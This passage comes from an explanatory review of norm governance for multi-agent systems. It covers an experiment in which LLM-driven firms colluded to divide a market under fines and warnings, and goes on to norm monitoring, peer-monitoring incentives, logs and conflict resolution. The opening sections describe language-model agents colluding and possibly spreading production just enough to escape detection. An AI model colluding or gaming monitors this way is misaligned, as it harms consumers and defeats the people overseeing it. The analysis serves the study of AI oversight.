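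Suspension is a sanction that works by regimentation, because the software sets the suspended firm's production to zero. Otherwise, the software does not change the quantities that firms choose. The Controller turned down 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

### Less collusion in all six configurations

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 2025 models that newer ones have since surpassed. Both firms ran on the same model in three of the six configurations and on different models in the other three. Each configuration had 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

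Each run receives a score from 0 to 4, called the collusion tier, which combines measures of concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares for a product, which is 0.5 when two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm spreads its production across the two products. Software compares both with their levels under competition, where concentration would be about 0.54. If the firms divide the market completely, concentration rises to 1, which is 86% above the competitive level, and the run falls in tier 4, "severe".

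| Firms | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Both GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Both Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| **Mean tier, all runs** | **3.10** | **3.02** | **1.82** |
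| **Runs with severe collusion** | **50.0%** | **44.4%** | **5.6%** |

The effect of the written prohibition depended on the model. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Under the sanctions, the mean fell in every configuration, but collusion did not disappear. With sanctions, 24.4% of runs still reached tier 3 or 4, compared with 71.1% of ungoverned runs, and no run under any regime scored 0.

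The fall is large and consistent enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. To allow for similarities between runs of the same configuration, the paper also treats each configuration as a single observation and reports *p* = 0.03125, the probability of such a consistent result if the regime made no difference. This value is less informative than it sounds, because it would have been the same if every configuration had improved only slightly. Six configurations can improve or worsen in 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and all six change in the same direction in only two of them, so *p* is 2/64, the lowest value the test can give with six configurations. The six are also not fully independent, because they combine the same three models.

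### Did the fines reduce collusion?

The Oracle checks for concentration and specialisation, and the collusion tier measures the same two things. A firm that learns to avoid fines by spreading its production therefore also improves its score, whether or not consumers benefit. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. Prices are again $70, the same as when the firms divide the market, and each firm earns $1,500, more than it would earn by competing. Yet the run would score 0, "no evidence" of collusion, because the firms sell equal amounts and neither specialises. The Oracle might detect that the firms' quantities were suspiciously similar, but the tier would not reflect this.

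No run scored 0, so the firms did not settle fully into that pattern. They may have moved partway towards it, but the results include no measure of prices or consumer welfare that would show whether they did. Combined profits fell from $79,829 to $66,815 per run, but fines and suspensions lower profits, just as competition does. The ungoverned firms were also less successful at colluding than their tiers might suggest. At least one run reached round 25, and if all runs lasted at least that long, the ungoverned pairs averaged at most $3,193 a round, compared with $2,889 under competition and $3,600 under a complete division.

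One of the institution's thresholds may also have influenced the score. To qualify for relief, firms had to reduce concentration to 0.65, a level 21% above the competitive level that still counts as "moderate" collusion (tier 2). Under the sanctions, average concentration was about 0.63, or 18% above the competitive level. We would expect such an average if firms diversified just enough to obtain relief, but it does not prove that they did. The threshold does not appear in the notices printed in the paper, so firms would have had to find it by trial and error.

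A more basic problem is that the notices changed along with the fines. Every round in the institutional regime, each firm read an instruction to "diversify across commodities", the number of clean rounds it had completed and its rival's standing with the regulator. The written prohibition also forbade market division, but it gave no feedback and told firms to maximise their own profit. More frequent and specific instructions might have reduced collusion even without fines.

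In round 25 of one GPT-5 Mini run, a firm read a notice that penalties were being applied at 100% of profits, but its most recent penalty, of $1,442, dated from round 11. The warning may have influenced the firm's decisions between those rounds even though it paid nothing. To separate the effects of warnings and fines, researchers could send the same notices with all fines set to zero. They could also impose the fines and state only the amount deducted.

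Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report running ablations, tests that change one part of a system at a time to see what each contributes. They varied the prominence of fines, the timing and number of credits, and how long a firm stayed at a given level of fine. The main text doesn't give the results, and neither do the appendices, which contain the firms' prompt, the written prohibition, three sample notices and an outline of the governance file.

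The team had also tuned the institution for this market. In trial runs, they discarded settings that failed to reduce severe market division, then checked the best candidates on a second family of models. They collected new runs for the final comparison, which guards against picking a version that did well by chance, but the chosen settings may still work well only in this market and on this score. The paper describes no similar search for the most effective written prohibition.

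The deterrence condition also does not fully explain what happened. If the threat of sanctions had been enough, the software would rarely have used them, but it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed nearly five fines per run. The sample notices name the kinds of behaviour being monitored and mention possible penalties, but only the notice to the penalised firm gives a fine rate, so a firm that had never been fined could not have calculated *pS* in advance. The firms seem to have changed their behaviour mainly after warnings and fines, or in response to repeated notices, and less because they had calculated that collusion would be unprofitable.

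The experiment therefore supports combining monitoring, notices and sanctions over a fixed prohibition in the prompt, at least for these models in this market. It did not compare sanctions with regimentation, under which the software could have rejected any set of quantities that concentrated production too heavily. That would have guaranteed a good score, but it might also have blocked a firm that specialised for legitimate reasons, such as lower costs.

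### Agents that don't mind, and rooms that get cold

A fine is an institutional fact, so sanctions work only on agents that value what the institution controls, as Ghoroghi (2026) points out in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*. The Cournot experiment met this condition because the prompt told each firm to maximise profit, which the fines reduced. An agent told to win a particular box of prawns at any price might treat a fine as part of the price.

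Other sanctions have the same limitation. Grossi and colleagues note that a ban fails if the agent doesn't mind it. A buyer that has finished its purchases, for example, loses nothing by being excluded. They also expect agents that understand norms to be hard to deter, since an agent that deliberately breaks a rule has probably already taken the sanction into account. A larger fine might even make speeding more attractive to the rich car owner described by Slavkovik and colleagues, because the owner wants to be seen paying it.

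Regimentation does not depend on what the agent values. Ghoroghi proposes using it in buildings where software agents control the heating and other equipment on behalf of tenants, owners and operators. A separate verifier would use a physical model of the building to predict what each command would do, and would block any command that would break a rule before it reached the equipment. Control engineers already use similar filters to keep machines within safe limits. Ghoroghi would also make the verifier independent of all the agents and answerable to the people they represent. It would have to give reasons for its refusals, which would be open to appeal. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no trial.

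Even this verifier can regiment only commands. A rule that a flat must stay above 18 degrees concerns a physical state, and the flat may get too cold even if every command complies. The model may be wrong, a sensor may drift, or the weather may turn colder than forecast. Refusing a command can also make the flat too cold if it leaves the heating off. Ghoroghi therefore requires a safe fallback program to take over after a refusal, and continued monitoring after an approval.

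Several agents can also use up a shared safety margin. If each permitted command draws on the building's limited electrical capacity, agents have a reason to submit requests before others take what is left. The verifier then needs a rule for dividing the capacity as well as a check on each command.

A rule to keep a flat warm is like a duty in that it can be broken without anyone doing anything. The software can refuse a command to turn the heating off, but if the boiler fails there is no command to refuse.

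## How does the institution find out that a norm was broken?

Governors can enforce a norm only if every act it covers passes through them, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. An auction can achieve this for bids, because nothing submitted another way counts as a bid. Other acts can escape the governors. Two buyers can agree by telephone not to bid against each other, then send the auction only valid messages. A label can give the wrong weight for a box of fish. An administrator can also misconfigure the network so that agents reach one another, or systems outside the institution, without going through a governor. The governors would report nothing unusual, because they would never receive that traffic.

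Hidden acts sometimes leave traces. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) give the example of black-market deals, which the authorities cannot observe, and the money laundering that follows, which they can detect. The buyers' agreement might similarly show up as low prices whenever both attend. But low prices could also have innocent explanations, as could the patterns that the Oracle looked for in the Cournot market.

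Even in an incomplete record, one observed act is enough to show that an agent fulfilled a duty or broke a ban, as Criado and Such point out. To show that an agent neglected a duty, however, the monitor must have observed everything the agents did. A constitutive rule can help by limiting what counts as fulfilling the duty. If only a transfer to the auction house counts as payment, the house's account shows every payment, so a missing transfer proves that the buyer has not paid.

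### Two drivers, one camera reading

A monitor with limited information can make two kinds of mistake. It makes a missed violation when an agent breaks a norm and the monitor does not report it, and a false accusation when it reports a violation that did not happen. (The literature is confusing on this point, because some papers use "false negative" for a missed violation and others for a false accusation.)

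Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, use the example of a road with a 60 mph limit. Cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph, but the camera registers only whether a car is going faster than 70:

| Actual speed | Camera reading | Did the driver break the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 70 or less | No |
| 70 mph | 70 or less | Yes |
| 80 mph | Over 70 | Yes |

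The camera gives the same reading, "70 or less", for journeys at 60 and at 70. If the authority fines every driver with that reading, it falsely accuses the one at 60. If it fines none of them, it misses the violation at 70.

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) describes a monitor by the set of histories that fit its observations. The monitor reports a violation if every history in the set breaks the norm, and compliance if every history complies. If only some of the histories break the norm, as with a reading of "70 or less", the monitor gives no verdict.

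They call a monitor sound if it makes no false accusations, and complete if it misses no violations. Under their reporting rule, a monitor is sound as long as its set of possible histories always includes what really happened. A faulty camera that records 80 for a car travelling at 60 fails this condition. Completeness is harder to achieve because the monitor must distinguish every violation from every lawful history that resembles it.

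Several monitors that are incomplete on their own can be complete in combination. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be on the stretch together. One monitor checks whether the left car crosses before the right car. If so, the left car must have broken the norm, but the monitor gives no verdict if both cars enter and leave at the same time.

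Three other monitors observe the moment when the left car enters. One checks whether the right car is still waiting, another whether it is already on the stretch, and the third whether it is entering at the same moment. Combining them leaves only the histories that none of them rules out, which is enough to detect every violation without false positives.

Monitors cost money, so designers also have to decide where to put them. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, study this choice under a fixed budget. Criado, in *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, presents a monitor that selects which resources to deploy. In simulations, it detected slightly less than an optimal selection would, but the optimal selection takes too long to compute for large systems.

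### Changing the norm to fit the monitor

If better cameras are too expensive, the authority can replace the norm with one that its existing camera can check. In the speeding example, the method of Alechina and colleagues replaces the ban on exceeding 60 mph with a ban on exceeding 70. Anyone who breaks the new limit has also broken the old one, so nobody is falsely accused, although drivers at 70 go undetected. Alechina and colleagues prove that their method gives the best possible approximation, meaning that no other norm the same camera can check without false accusations would detect more violations.

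An institution with an inaccurate clock must adjust for the error differently when enforcing duties and bans. Suppose an auction house's clock may be up to five minutes fast or slow. If a buyer must pay by noon, the house should report a missed deadline only once the clock reads 12:05, when noon has certainly passed. If bidding is banned until noon, the house should stop reporting bids as violations when the clock reads 11:55, because the ban may already have ended.

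The same approach works when a norm requires judgement. Alechina and colleagues mention a university that requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer who sends neither has clearly broken the norm, while one who sends a grade and a few empty sentences passes the check.

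The method relies only on facts the designer has stated, such as that a car has one speed at a time, and not on coincidences. Even if every speeding car so far had been red, the method would not produce a ban on red cars, because a law-abiding driver might buy one.

Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms the institution enforces, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But a driver who knows that the camera enforces a limit of 70 can drive at 70 without being fined. Publishing the enforced limit is fair to drivers but weakens the original limit, and keeping it secret protects the original only until drivers notice who gets fined.

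### Working out what nobody observed

Criado and Such infer the unobserved actions from the observed ones, without changing the norm or the cameras. In their example, three robots start in offices A, D and E of a building where only some corridors have cameras. A norm forbids robots to enter an office that another robot occupies.

Robot 1 moves from A to B, and a camera records it. Robots 2 and 3 leave D and E through corridors without cameras, and both go to A. At the next step, a camera records robot 3 travelling from A to B. Robot 3 must therefore have moved into A, where robot 1 had been at the start of the previous step, so robot 3 broke the norm. Robot 2 could have gone only to A or E. Other robots had been in both offices, so robot 2 broke the norm either way. The institution could not have detected either violation from the recorded movements alone.

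Criado and Such tested a fast version of this method in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots:

| Corridors with cameras | Violations detected from recorded movements alone | Violations detected with inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

Inference helps considerably when the cameras cover part of the building, but it needs some observations to work from. A more exhaustive version considers every combination of movements that fits the observations. It took too long for most of the large buildings, and in small ones it did about as well as the fast version. In randomly generated tests with more complicated actions and several norms, it detected about 18% more violations on average than the fast version.

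The method makes no false accusations as long as the monitor has a complete list of possible actions and only those actions change the world. Both conditions are easier to meet in a simulation than in a real building. The case against robot 2 depends on every robot moving at every step. If robot 2 could have stayed in D, it might be innocent.

Robot 2 also had no lawful move. Criado and Such say that their method detects violations without deciding who is responsible, and that a case like this can reveal a badly designed norm. An institution that fined robot 2 automatically would be punishing it for the designer's mistake.

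### Who monitors, and who pays?

AMELI's operator runs a governor for every agent and so bears the cost of monitoring. Operators could try to recover this cost through fines, but an agent in an open system may leave and return under another name instead of paying. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) propose that the agents monitor one another in return for tokens.

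One example is a website where agents post content. Posting costs one token, and an agent that checks a submission earns tokens only if it finds a violation. If 20% of submissions break the rules by accident, the reward is 1/0.2 = 5 tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough to pay for one post. Agents volunteer to check when their supply of tokens falls below a threshold.

The total number of tokens has to stay constant, because nobody would need to volunteer if there were too many and agents could not afford to post if there were too few. Each posting fee therefore goes to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent pays each reward. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by spending its tokens and rejoining under a new name.

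Alechina and colleagues prove that, with enough sufficiently patient agents, this arrangement is stable, meaning that no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently. Every submission gets checked, and no bad ones appear on the site. The proof assumes that a check always finds any violation and that the finder can easily prove it to others. The proof does not rule out another stable outcome in which nobody checks anything. The site can publish the intended strategy and ask agents to follow it, but this works only if enough of them do.

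Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) also simulated the scheme in an earlier version of the work, *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the predicted one for a million rounds. Even when the tokens were very unequally distributed at the start, the distribution came close to the predicted one within about five rounds per agent. However, the simulated agents were programmed to volunteer whenever they had fewer tokens than the threshold, so these results concern the supply of tokens, not whether real agents would choose to monitor.

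This scheme cannot enforce the rules perfectly when agents break them deliberately. If monitors caught every violation, nobody would attempt one. The monitors would then find nothing, earn nothing and stop checking, and violations would become profitable again.

The solution is to tolerate a few violations. Suppose a bad submission is worth twice as much to its author as a good one. If the site checks half of all submissions and discards the bad ones it finds, a bad submission succeeds half the time and is worth the same on average as a good one. The designer then chooses a tolerable rate of bad submissions, such as 1%, and sets the reward at 100 tokens. If the rate rises to 2%, the site checks 75% of submissions. If it falls to 0.5%, the site stops checking until the rate rises again.

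This kind of institution needs some violations to keep its monitors interested, which is odd. It is also not entirely fair, because the agent that pays a reward is chosen at random, so an agent that never breaks the rules contributes as much as one that often does. Random selection does prevent one kind of fraud, in which an agent submits something bad so that a friend can find it and collect the reward. The friends are as likely to have to pay the reward as to earn it.

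Whether a norm was broken is sometimes a matter of opinion, as when the norm requires an encyclopedia article to be balanced. For these cases, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) replaces the single monitor with a randomly chosen committee. A member who votes against the majority pays a token. A member who votes with the majority earns a reward if the majority rejects the article and nothing if it accepts it. Members who vote without reading the article lose tokens on average. Honest mistakes still produce some bad articles, so the committee has something to find even if nobody breaks the rules on purpose.

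If each member of a ten-member committee misjudges one article in ten, independently of the others, the committee accepts about 0.015% of bad articles. Alechina and colleagues state that both error rates are below 0.05%, but under their rule a tie counts as a rejection, so the committee rejects about 0.16% of good articles. Independence matters more than this discrepancy, because members that all run on the same language model may make the same mistakes, in which case the extra votes add little.

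### What a log can prove later

Software can add entries to an append-only log but cannot change or remove existing ones. The log preserves evidence of violations but does not prevent them. The website in the token scheme requires agents to sign everything they submit. The signature identifies the author and counts as a statement that the content follows the rules. If someone discovers a violation months later, the author cannot easily deny having submitted the content.

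A log also allows later observations to settle earlier questions. In the robot example, the monitor could work out where robot 3 had gone only after a camera recorded its next move, and it needed a record of the previous step to do so. Two institutions can also combine their logs later to rule out histories that neither could rule out alone.

An accused agent can use the log too. If an auction house claims that a buyer missed a deadline, the buyer can point to the entry for its payment. An appeal may also depend on how reliable the monitor was. Ghoroghi wants the verifier in a building to report its uncertainty. If the log stores that figure with each decision, a reviewer can tell a clear violation from one within the margin of error.

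But a log cannot supply information that the monitor never had. A car travelling at 70 mph is logged as "70 or less", however securely the authority stores the entry. The buyers' telephone call has no entry. Unless mediation was complete and the software recorded every event, a missing entry does not show that something did not happen. An operator that controls the software could also keep an inconvenient event out of the log. A signed receipt for each message would give the buyer independent proof that the auction house had received the buyer's payment.

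## What happens when two norms conflict?

Two norms conflict when complying with one means violating the other. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues give an example in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*. One norm forbids everyone to share any information with a certain agent, and a later norm obliges everyone to share a particular report with all agents. Anyone who holds the report violates the first norm by sending it to that agent and the second by withholding it.

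A permission and a prohibition on the same act clash less than an obligation and a prohibition do. An agent can comply with both by not acting, since it doesn't have to use a permission. *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, 2007) calls this an inconsistency and reserves "conflict" for acts that are both obliged and forbidden. Other authors use "conflict" for both, and a few swap the two terms. An inconsistency is still a problem for the institution, because if an agent relies on the permission and acts, the monitor has to decide whether to record a violation.

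Even sensible rules can produce conflicts, because the software creates many norms while the institution is running. For example, an accepted offer obliges the buyer to pay, but the same buyer may already be banned from spending after missing a payment in another scene. The designer wrote both rules but could not know which buyer, seller and sum they would apply to.

### A three-part test

In *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe how software can find such clashes. Each of their norms refers to an agent, a role and an action, and may leave some of the details blank. It can also limit the values that fill the blanks, and it has a time when it takes effect and a time when it expires. A prohibition clashes with an obligation or a permission if it passes three tests:

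1. *The terms match.* The software can fill the blanks so that both norms refer to the same agent, role and action.
2. *The constraints can hold together.* Some set of values satisfies the limits in both norms.
3. *The active periods overlap.*

The first test uses unification, a standard technique from automated theorem proving for finding values that make two templates identical. "Deliver copper to ___" and "deliver ___ to Jules" unify, because both can become "deliver copper to Jules". "Deliver copper to ___" and "deliver iron to ___" do not unify, because the metals differ whichever customer is filled in.

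The paper's own example uses abstract symbols. Any agent in any role may do *p(c, X)* if *X* is above 50, but agent *a* in role *b* may not do *p(Y, Z)* if *Z* is below 100. To make this concrete, let *p* stand for buying, *c* for copper, and the numbers for kilograms. Anyone may then buy more than 50 kg of copper, but agent *a* in role *b* may not buy less than 100 kg of anything. The terms match if the buyer is *a*, the role is *b*, the goods are copper and the two amounts are equal. The constraints hold together for any amount between 50 and 100:

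| Copper that agent *a* wants to buy | Does the permission apply? | Does the prohibition apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kg | No | Yes |
| 75 kg | Yes | Yes |
| 120 kg | Yes | No |

The two norms conflict only over purchases like the one in the middle row. If the permission expired in March and the prohibition began in April, they would not conflict.

### Narrowing one of the norms

Once the software has found an overlap between two norms, it can remove the overlap by narrowing one of them, which Kollingbaum and colleagues call curtailment. In their example, agents move blocks, and the action *shift(X, Y, Z)* moves block *X* from the top of *Y* to the top of *Z*. One norm prohibits everyone from moving block *a*, and another permits everyone to move *a* off block *r*. Adding the condition *Y ≠ r* to the prohibition removes the overlap. Agents may then move *a* off *r*, but not off any other block.

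The new condition comes from the permission, which applies when *X = a* and *Y = r*. A move falls outside the permission if either condition fails, so negating them one at a time gives two possible repairs:

- Adding *Y ≠ r* leaves a ban on moving block *a* from anywhere except *r*.
- Adding *X ≠ a* leaves a ban on moving block *a* when the block is not *a*. No move fits that description, so the ban is empty.

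Kollingbaum and colleagues replace the old prohibition with all the repaired versions, and an act is forbidden if any version forbids it. The empty version therefore has no effect, and the prototype in the companion paper discards it. A programmer who kept only the version with *X ≠ a* would have lifted the ban on moving block *a* altogether.

Another example shows why the software needs to keep all the versions that can apply. With the same reading of the symbols, nobody may buy more than 50 kg of copper. A new permission then lets agent *a*, in role *r*, buy more than 100 kg of anything. The permission has three conditions, so the ban splits into three:

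| Condition added to the ban | Purchases above 50 kg that this version still forbids |
|---|---|
| The buyer is not *a* | Any purchase by another agent |
| The role is not *r* | Any purchase by an agent in another role, including *a* |
| The amount is at most 100 kg | Any purchase of up to 100 kg, whoever the buyer is |

Together, the three versions forbid everything the old ban forbade except purchases above 100 kg by *a* in role *r*. If the software kept only the last version, every agent could buy 200 kg.

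Repeated splitting can require a lot of computation. A second permission may clash with all three versions and split each of them again. In the worst case, ten permissions with three conditions each could turn a single ban into 3¹⁰ = 59,049 norms. In their 2017 survey, *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues report that a later version of the method takes exponential time in the worst case.

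Anyone who implements the method should also correct two easily fixed mistakes in the algorithm for adding a norm, which both papers print in much the same form. The algorithm starts with an empty result and fills it only when it finds a conflict, so adding a norm that conflicts with none of the existing ones returns an empty set. If the new norm conflicts with two others, the result for the second overwrites the result for the first.

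A deeper limitation is that the method treats an obligation as covering every value in its range. As Kollingbaum and colleagues acknowledge, an obligation normally requires an agent to act once, with one of the possible values. In an example from the companion paper, an agent must deploy a sensor at a grid position with *x* from 10 to 50 and *y* from 5 to 45, but a prohibition covers positions with *x* from 5 to 60 and *y* from 15 to 40. The software finds the overlap and cuts the prohibition down to two strips, one on each side of the obligation's area. An agent with a single sensor could instead put it at (20, 10), fulfilling the obligation without breaking the original prohibition. For obligations of this kind, the software should look for a permitted way to comply before it weakens a prohibition.

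### Obligations that pass between activities

Norms can also come from different parts of an institution. Gaertner and colleagues describe an online marketplace with six activities, which correspond to scenes: registration, negotiation, contract, payment, delivery and exit. An agent can take part in several at once, and what it does in one can create a duty in another. For example, a payment can oblige a warehouse manager to deliver the goods.

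To handle conflicts between norms, an electronic institution can add a layer called a normative structure. Each activity has a normative state, which lists the messages agents have sent there and the norms currently in force. Each rule in the structure adds a norm to an activity, or removes one, when messages or norms in one or more activities match the rule's conditions.

Like García-Camino and colleagues, Gaertner and colleagues object that a governor working only from its own agent's messages cannot apply all such rules. Their main example is not the best evidence for this, because the warehouse manager is also the accountant who receives the payment message, so the manager's own governor could create the duty to deliver.

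Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues (2011) give a better example in *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems*, an expanded version of the work. When a seller becomes obliged to deliver copper, a distributor becomes obliged to supply the seller, and a manufacturer to supply the distributor. The manufacturer has neither sent nor received a message, so its governor has nothing to act on unless another mediator notifies it of the duty, as Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers do with query budgets.

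A normative structure divides the work among several managers, unlike García-Camino and colleagues' shared store. In the 2011 design, which extends AMELI, each scene manager keeps the norms for its own scene and resolves conflicts among them. New institutional agents called normative managers apply the rules that connect the scenes. An operator can use a single normative manager or as many as one per rule. The paper describes this architecture but does not measure its speed.

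### Rod, Jules and 350 kg of copper

Gaertner and colleagues show how a conflict can arise between two activities. Jules, a client, is obliged to pay £400 for 350 kg of copper and to inform Rod, the accountant. Rod is also a warehouse manager, and a norm in the delivery activity forbids him to deliver anything to Jules. The software then works as follows:

1. Jules sends the payment message. The payment activity records it and notifies the rule that connects payment with delivery.
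2. The rule asks the payment activity for matching messages and norms. It finds both the obligation to pay and the message that fulfils it, and fills in its blanks with Jules, Rod, copper and 350 kg.
3. The rule sends the delivery activity a command to add an obligation for Rod to deliver 350 kg of copper to Jules.
4. Before adding it, the delivery activity compares the obligation with its existing prohibitions. The ban on delivering anything to Jules matches if "anything" is copper and the amount is 350 kg.
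5. The software attaches these values to the ban as an exception and adds the obligation.

Rod must now deliver the copper but still may not deliver anything else to Jules. Read literally, the exception covers only a delivery of exactly 350 kg, so Rod would break the ban by sending the copper in two loads of 175 kg. (Strictly, both norms govern the message that reports a delivery, which this institution counts as the delivery itself.)

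The algorithm treats each kind of new norm differently:

| New norm | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Permission | Adds it |
| Obligation | Adds it. Attaches an exception to each conflicting prohibition that has blanks, and deletes each one that has none |
| Prohibition with blanks | Adds it, with an exception for each conflicting obligation |
| Prohibition without blanks | Discards it if it conflicts with an obligation, and otherwise adds it |

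Obligations therefore always override bans, whichever norm came first. In an example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, an agent owes another agent 2 euros for one item and 20 euros for a second, and the institution then forbids it to pay that agent for anything. The software adds the ban with two exceptions, so the agent can still settle its debts. That result is sensible, but in other cases a ban should override an obligation. Gaertner and colleagues mention that in some systems it may be preferable for agents to refrain from acting when norms conflict, and that the same method could curtail obligations instead.

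The last two rows of the table lead to a worse problem, because the software can lose a prohibition permanently. Suppose inspectors find that a 350 kg batch of copper is contaminated, and the institution forbids Rod to deliver it to Jules. If this prohibition has no blanks, the software deletes it when it conflicts with the obligation to deliver the batch. If the parties later cancel the sale, the software removes the obligation and any exceptions it caused. A general prohibition on deliveries to Jules would then apply in full again, but the one on the contaminated batch would not return, because the software has kept no record of it. The most precise prohibitions, which somebody probably wrote with a particular danger in mind, are the easiest to lose. The 2011 version treats them the same way.

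The companion paper by Kollingbaum and colleagues avoids this loss by keeping a history of every norm that the software has added. To remove a norm, the software returns to the set of norms that existed before it was added, then adds all the later ones again. This restores any prohibition that the removed norm had weakened or displaced. The method needs more storage, and each removal takes longer because the later norms must be added again. Gaertner and colleagues' algorithm could avoid the loss more simply by marking a specific prohibition as suspended instead of deleting it.

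### Can designers rule out conflicts in advance?

Gaertner and colleagues argue that it is impractical for a designer to check in advance that no conflict will ever arise, so run-time repairs are still needed. Software can easily check whether the current norms conflict by comparing them in pairs, but checking every situation that the agents' future actions might produce is much harder.

To measure how hard it is to detect conflicts between norms, one paper translates normative structures into coloured Petri nets, in which the tokens carry data such as names and amounts. It then treats the search for a possible conflict as a reachability problem, which means determining whether a net can arrive at a given arrangement of tokens. The paper describes this problem as NP-complete for ordinary Petri nets and concludes that designers cannot expect an answer in a reasonable time.

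Reachability is far harder than that. Richard Lipton had shown by 1976 that it can require exponential memory. In 2021, Jérôme Leroux, and separately Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, completed the proof that it is Ackermann-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

But finding a conflict only requires knowing whether the net can reach some state that contains an obligation and a matching prohibition, whatever other tokens it holds. This is the coverability problem, which is EXPSPACE-complete for ordinary Petri nets. The memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the net, so coverability is much easier than reachability but still provably harder than any NP-complete problem.

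Even the corrected figure does not show that checking normative structures is hard. The paper translates normative structures into Petri nets, which means that a method for checking nets will also work for normative structures. To prove that normative structures are hard to check, the paper would have to translate hard problems about nets into normative structures. This would be possible if the agents' activities could be arbitrary Petri nets, since a designer could then attach a conflict to any state that is hard to analyse, but the paper doesn't make this argument.

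Whether an algorithm can always give an answer also depends on the data. The tokens in the paper's translation carry text and whole numbers. If these values have no limit, coloured nets can be more powerful than ordinary ones, and there may be no such algorithm. If the agents, goods, amounts and times all come from finite lists, and each possible norm is simply in force or not, the number of states is finite and an exhaustive search must end. The search may still take far too long, since 50 possible norms allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a thousand trillion.

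Despite these corrections, the practical advice to detect conflicts at run time still makes sense, because a designer often cannot check everything that agents might do in a large institution. The 2011 paper keeps this advice and leaves out the Petri nets, although Santos and colleagues still describe the intractability as proved.

Checks at the design stage are still useful. Santos and colleagues list several, including one that always finishes and finds all the conflicts it covers, though it works only for a restricted contract language. Vasconcelos and Norman proposed a check in 2009 that takes less computation. It compares the rules that create norms and looks for pairs that could fire together and produce a conflict. It will raise some false alarms if the designer doesn't check whether agents can actually bring about the conditions for both rules, but a few are acceptable when the aim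 is to find mistakes before opening a market.

### Which norm should win?

Curtailment removes an overlap but does not determine which norm to narrow. Kollingbaum and colleagues leave this to policies that the designer writes. One of their examples curtails a prohibition if the permission it clashes with is newer. Legal systems have three traditional principles for such choices:

- *Rank.* The norm from the higher authority wins, so a local official cannot override parliament.
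- *Recency.* The newer norm wins, so a legislature can change the law without first finding and repealing every older rule.
- *Specificity.* The more specific norm wins. Cholvy and Cuppens give the example of table manners that forbid eating with one's fingers but permit it for asparagus. If the general rule won, the exception would never apply.

These principles can disagree, as a case from Kollingbaum and colleagues shows. A research project's contract with its funder forbids anyone to publish the data. The project's software agent needs a service to analyse the data, and can choose between a commercial service that charges a fee and a free public one that requires its users to publish their data. If the agent chooses the free service, it acquires an obligation to publish, which conflicts with the funder's ban. Kollingbaum and colleagues resolve the conflict by curtailing the ban. Because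 the obligation covers any data, nothing is left of the ban and the software removes it.

A policy of preferring the newer norm gives this result, but preferring the norm from the higher-ranking issuer would favor the funder. The funder has the better case, since otherwise anyone could escape a ban by promising a third party to break it. A designer could not write a policy based on rank in this version of the method, because its norms do not specify who issued them. Norms in the later version that Santos and colleagues describe can include the issuing authority.

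Şensoy and colleagues (2012) sensibly apply the recency principle only to norms from the same authority, and the specificity principle only to norms within the same organisation. Under these limits, the analysis service could not override the funder merely by issuing a later rule.

Another approach ranks roles instead of individual norms. In Cholvy and Cuppens's example, a Christian ought not to kill, but a soldier ought to kill an enemy when ordered to. If the soldier role ranks higher, all its norms override the Christian's. This settles every conflict between the two roles at once, which is convenient for software but crude. Cholvy and Cuppens accept that in moral dilemmas the ranking may depend on the individual.

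When many norms conflict, it can help to consider them together. According to Santos and colleagues, Oren and colleagues (2008) draw a graph in which each norm is a point and a line joins each conflicting pair. Preferences about who issued the norms, or about obligations and prohibitions, remove some of the lines. The agent then drops norms until no lines remain. One method picks a line at random and drops the norm with the lower priority. Another keeps the largest set of norms that do not conflict with one another. If a duty to attend a meeting clashes with three other duties that are compatible with one another, this method drops the duty to attend. This method gives a trivial duty the same weight as a serious one, and finding the largest set is hard for big graphs.

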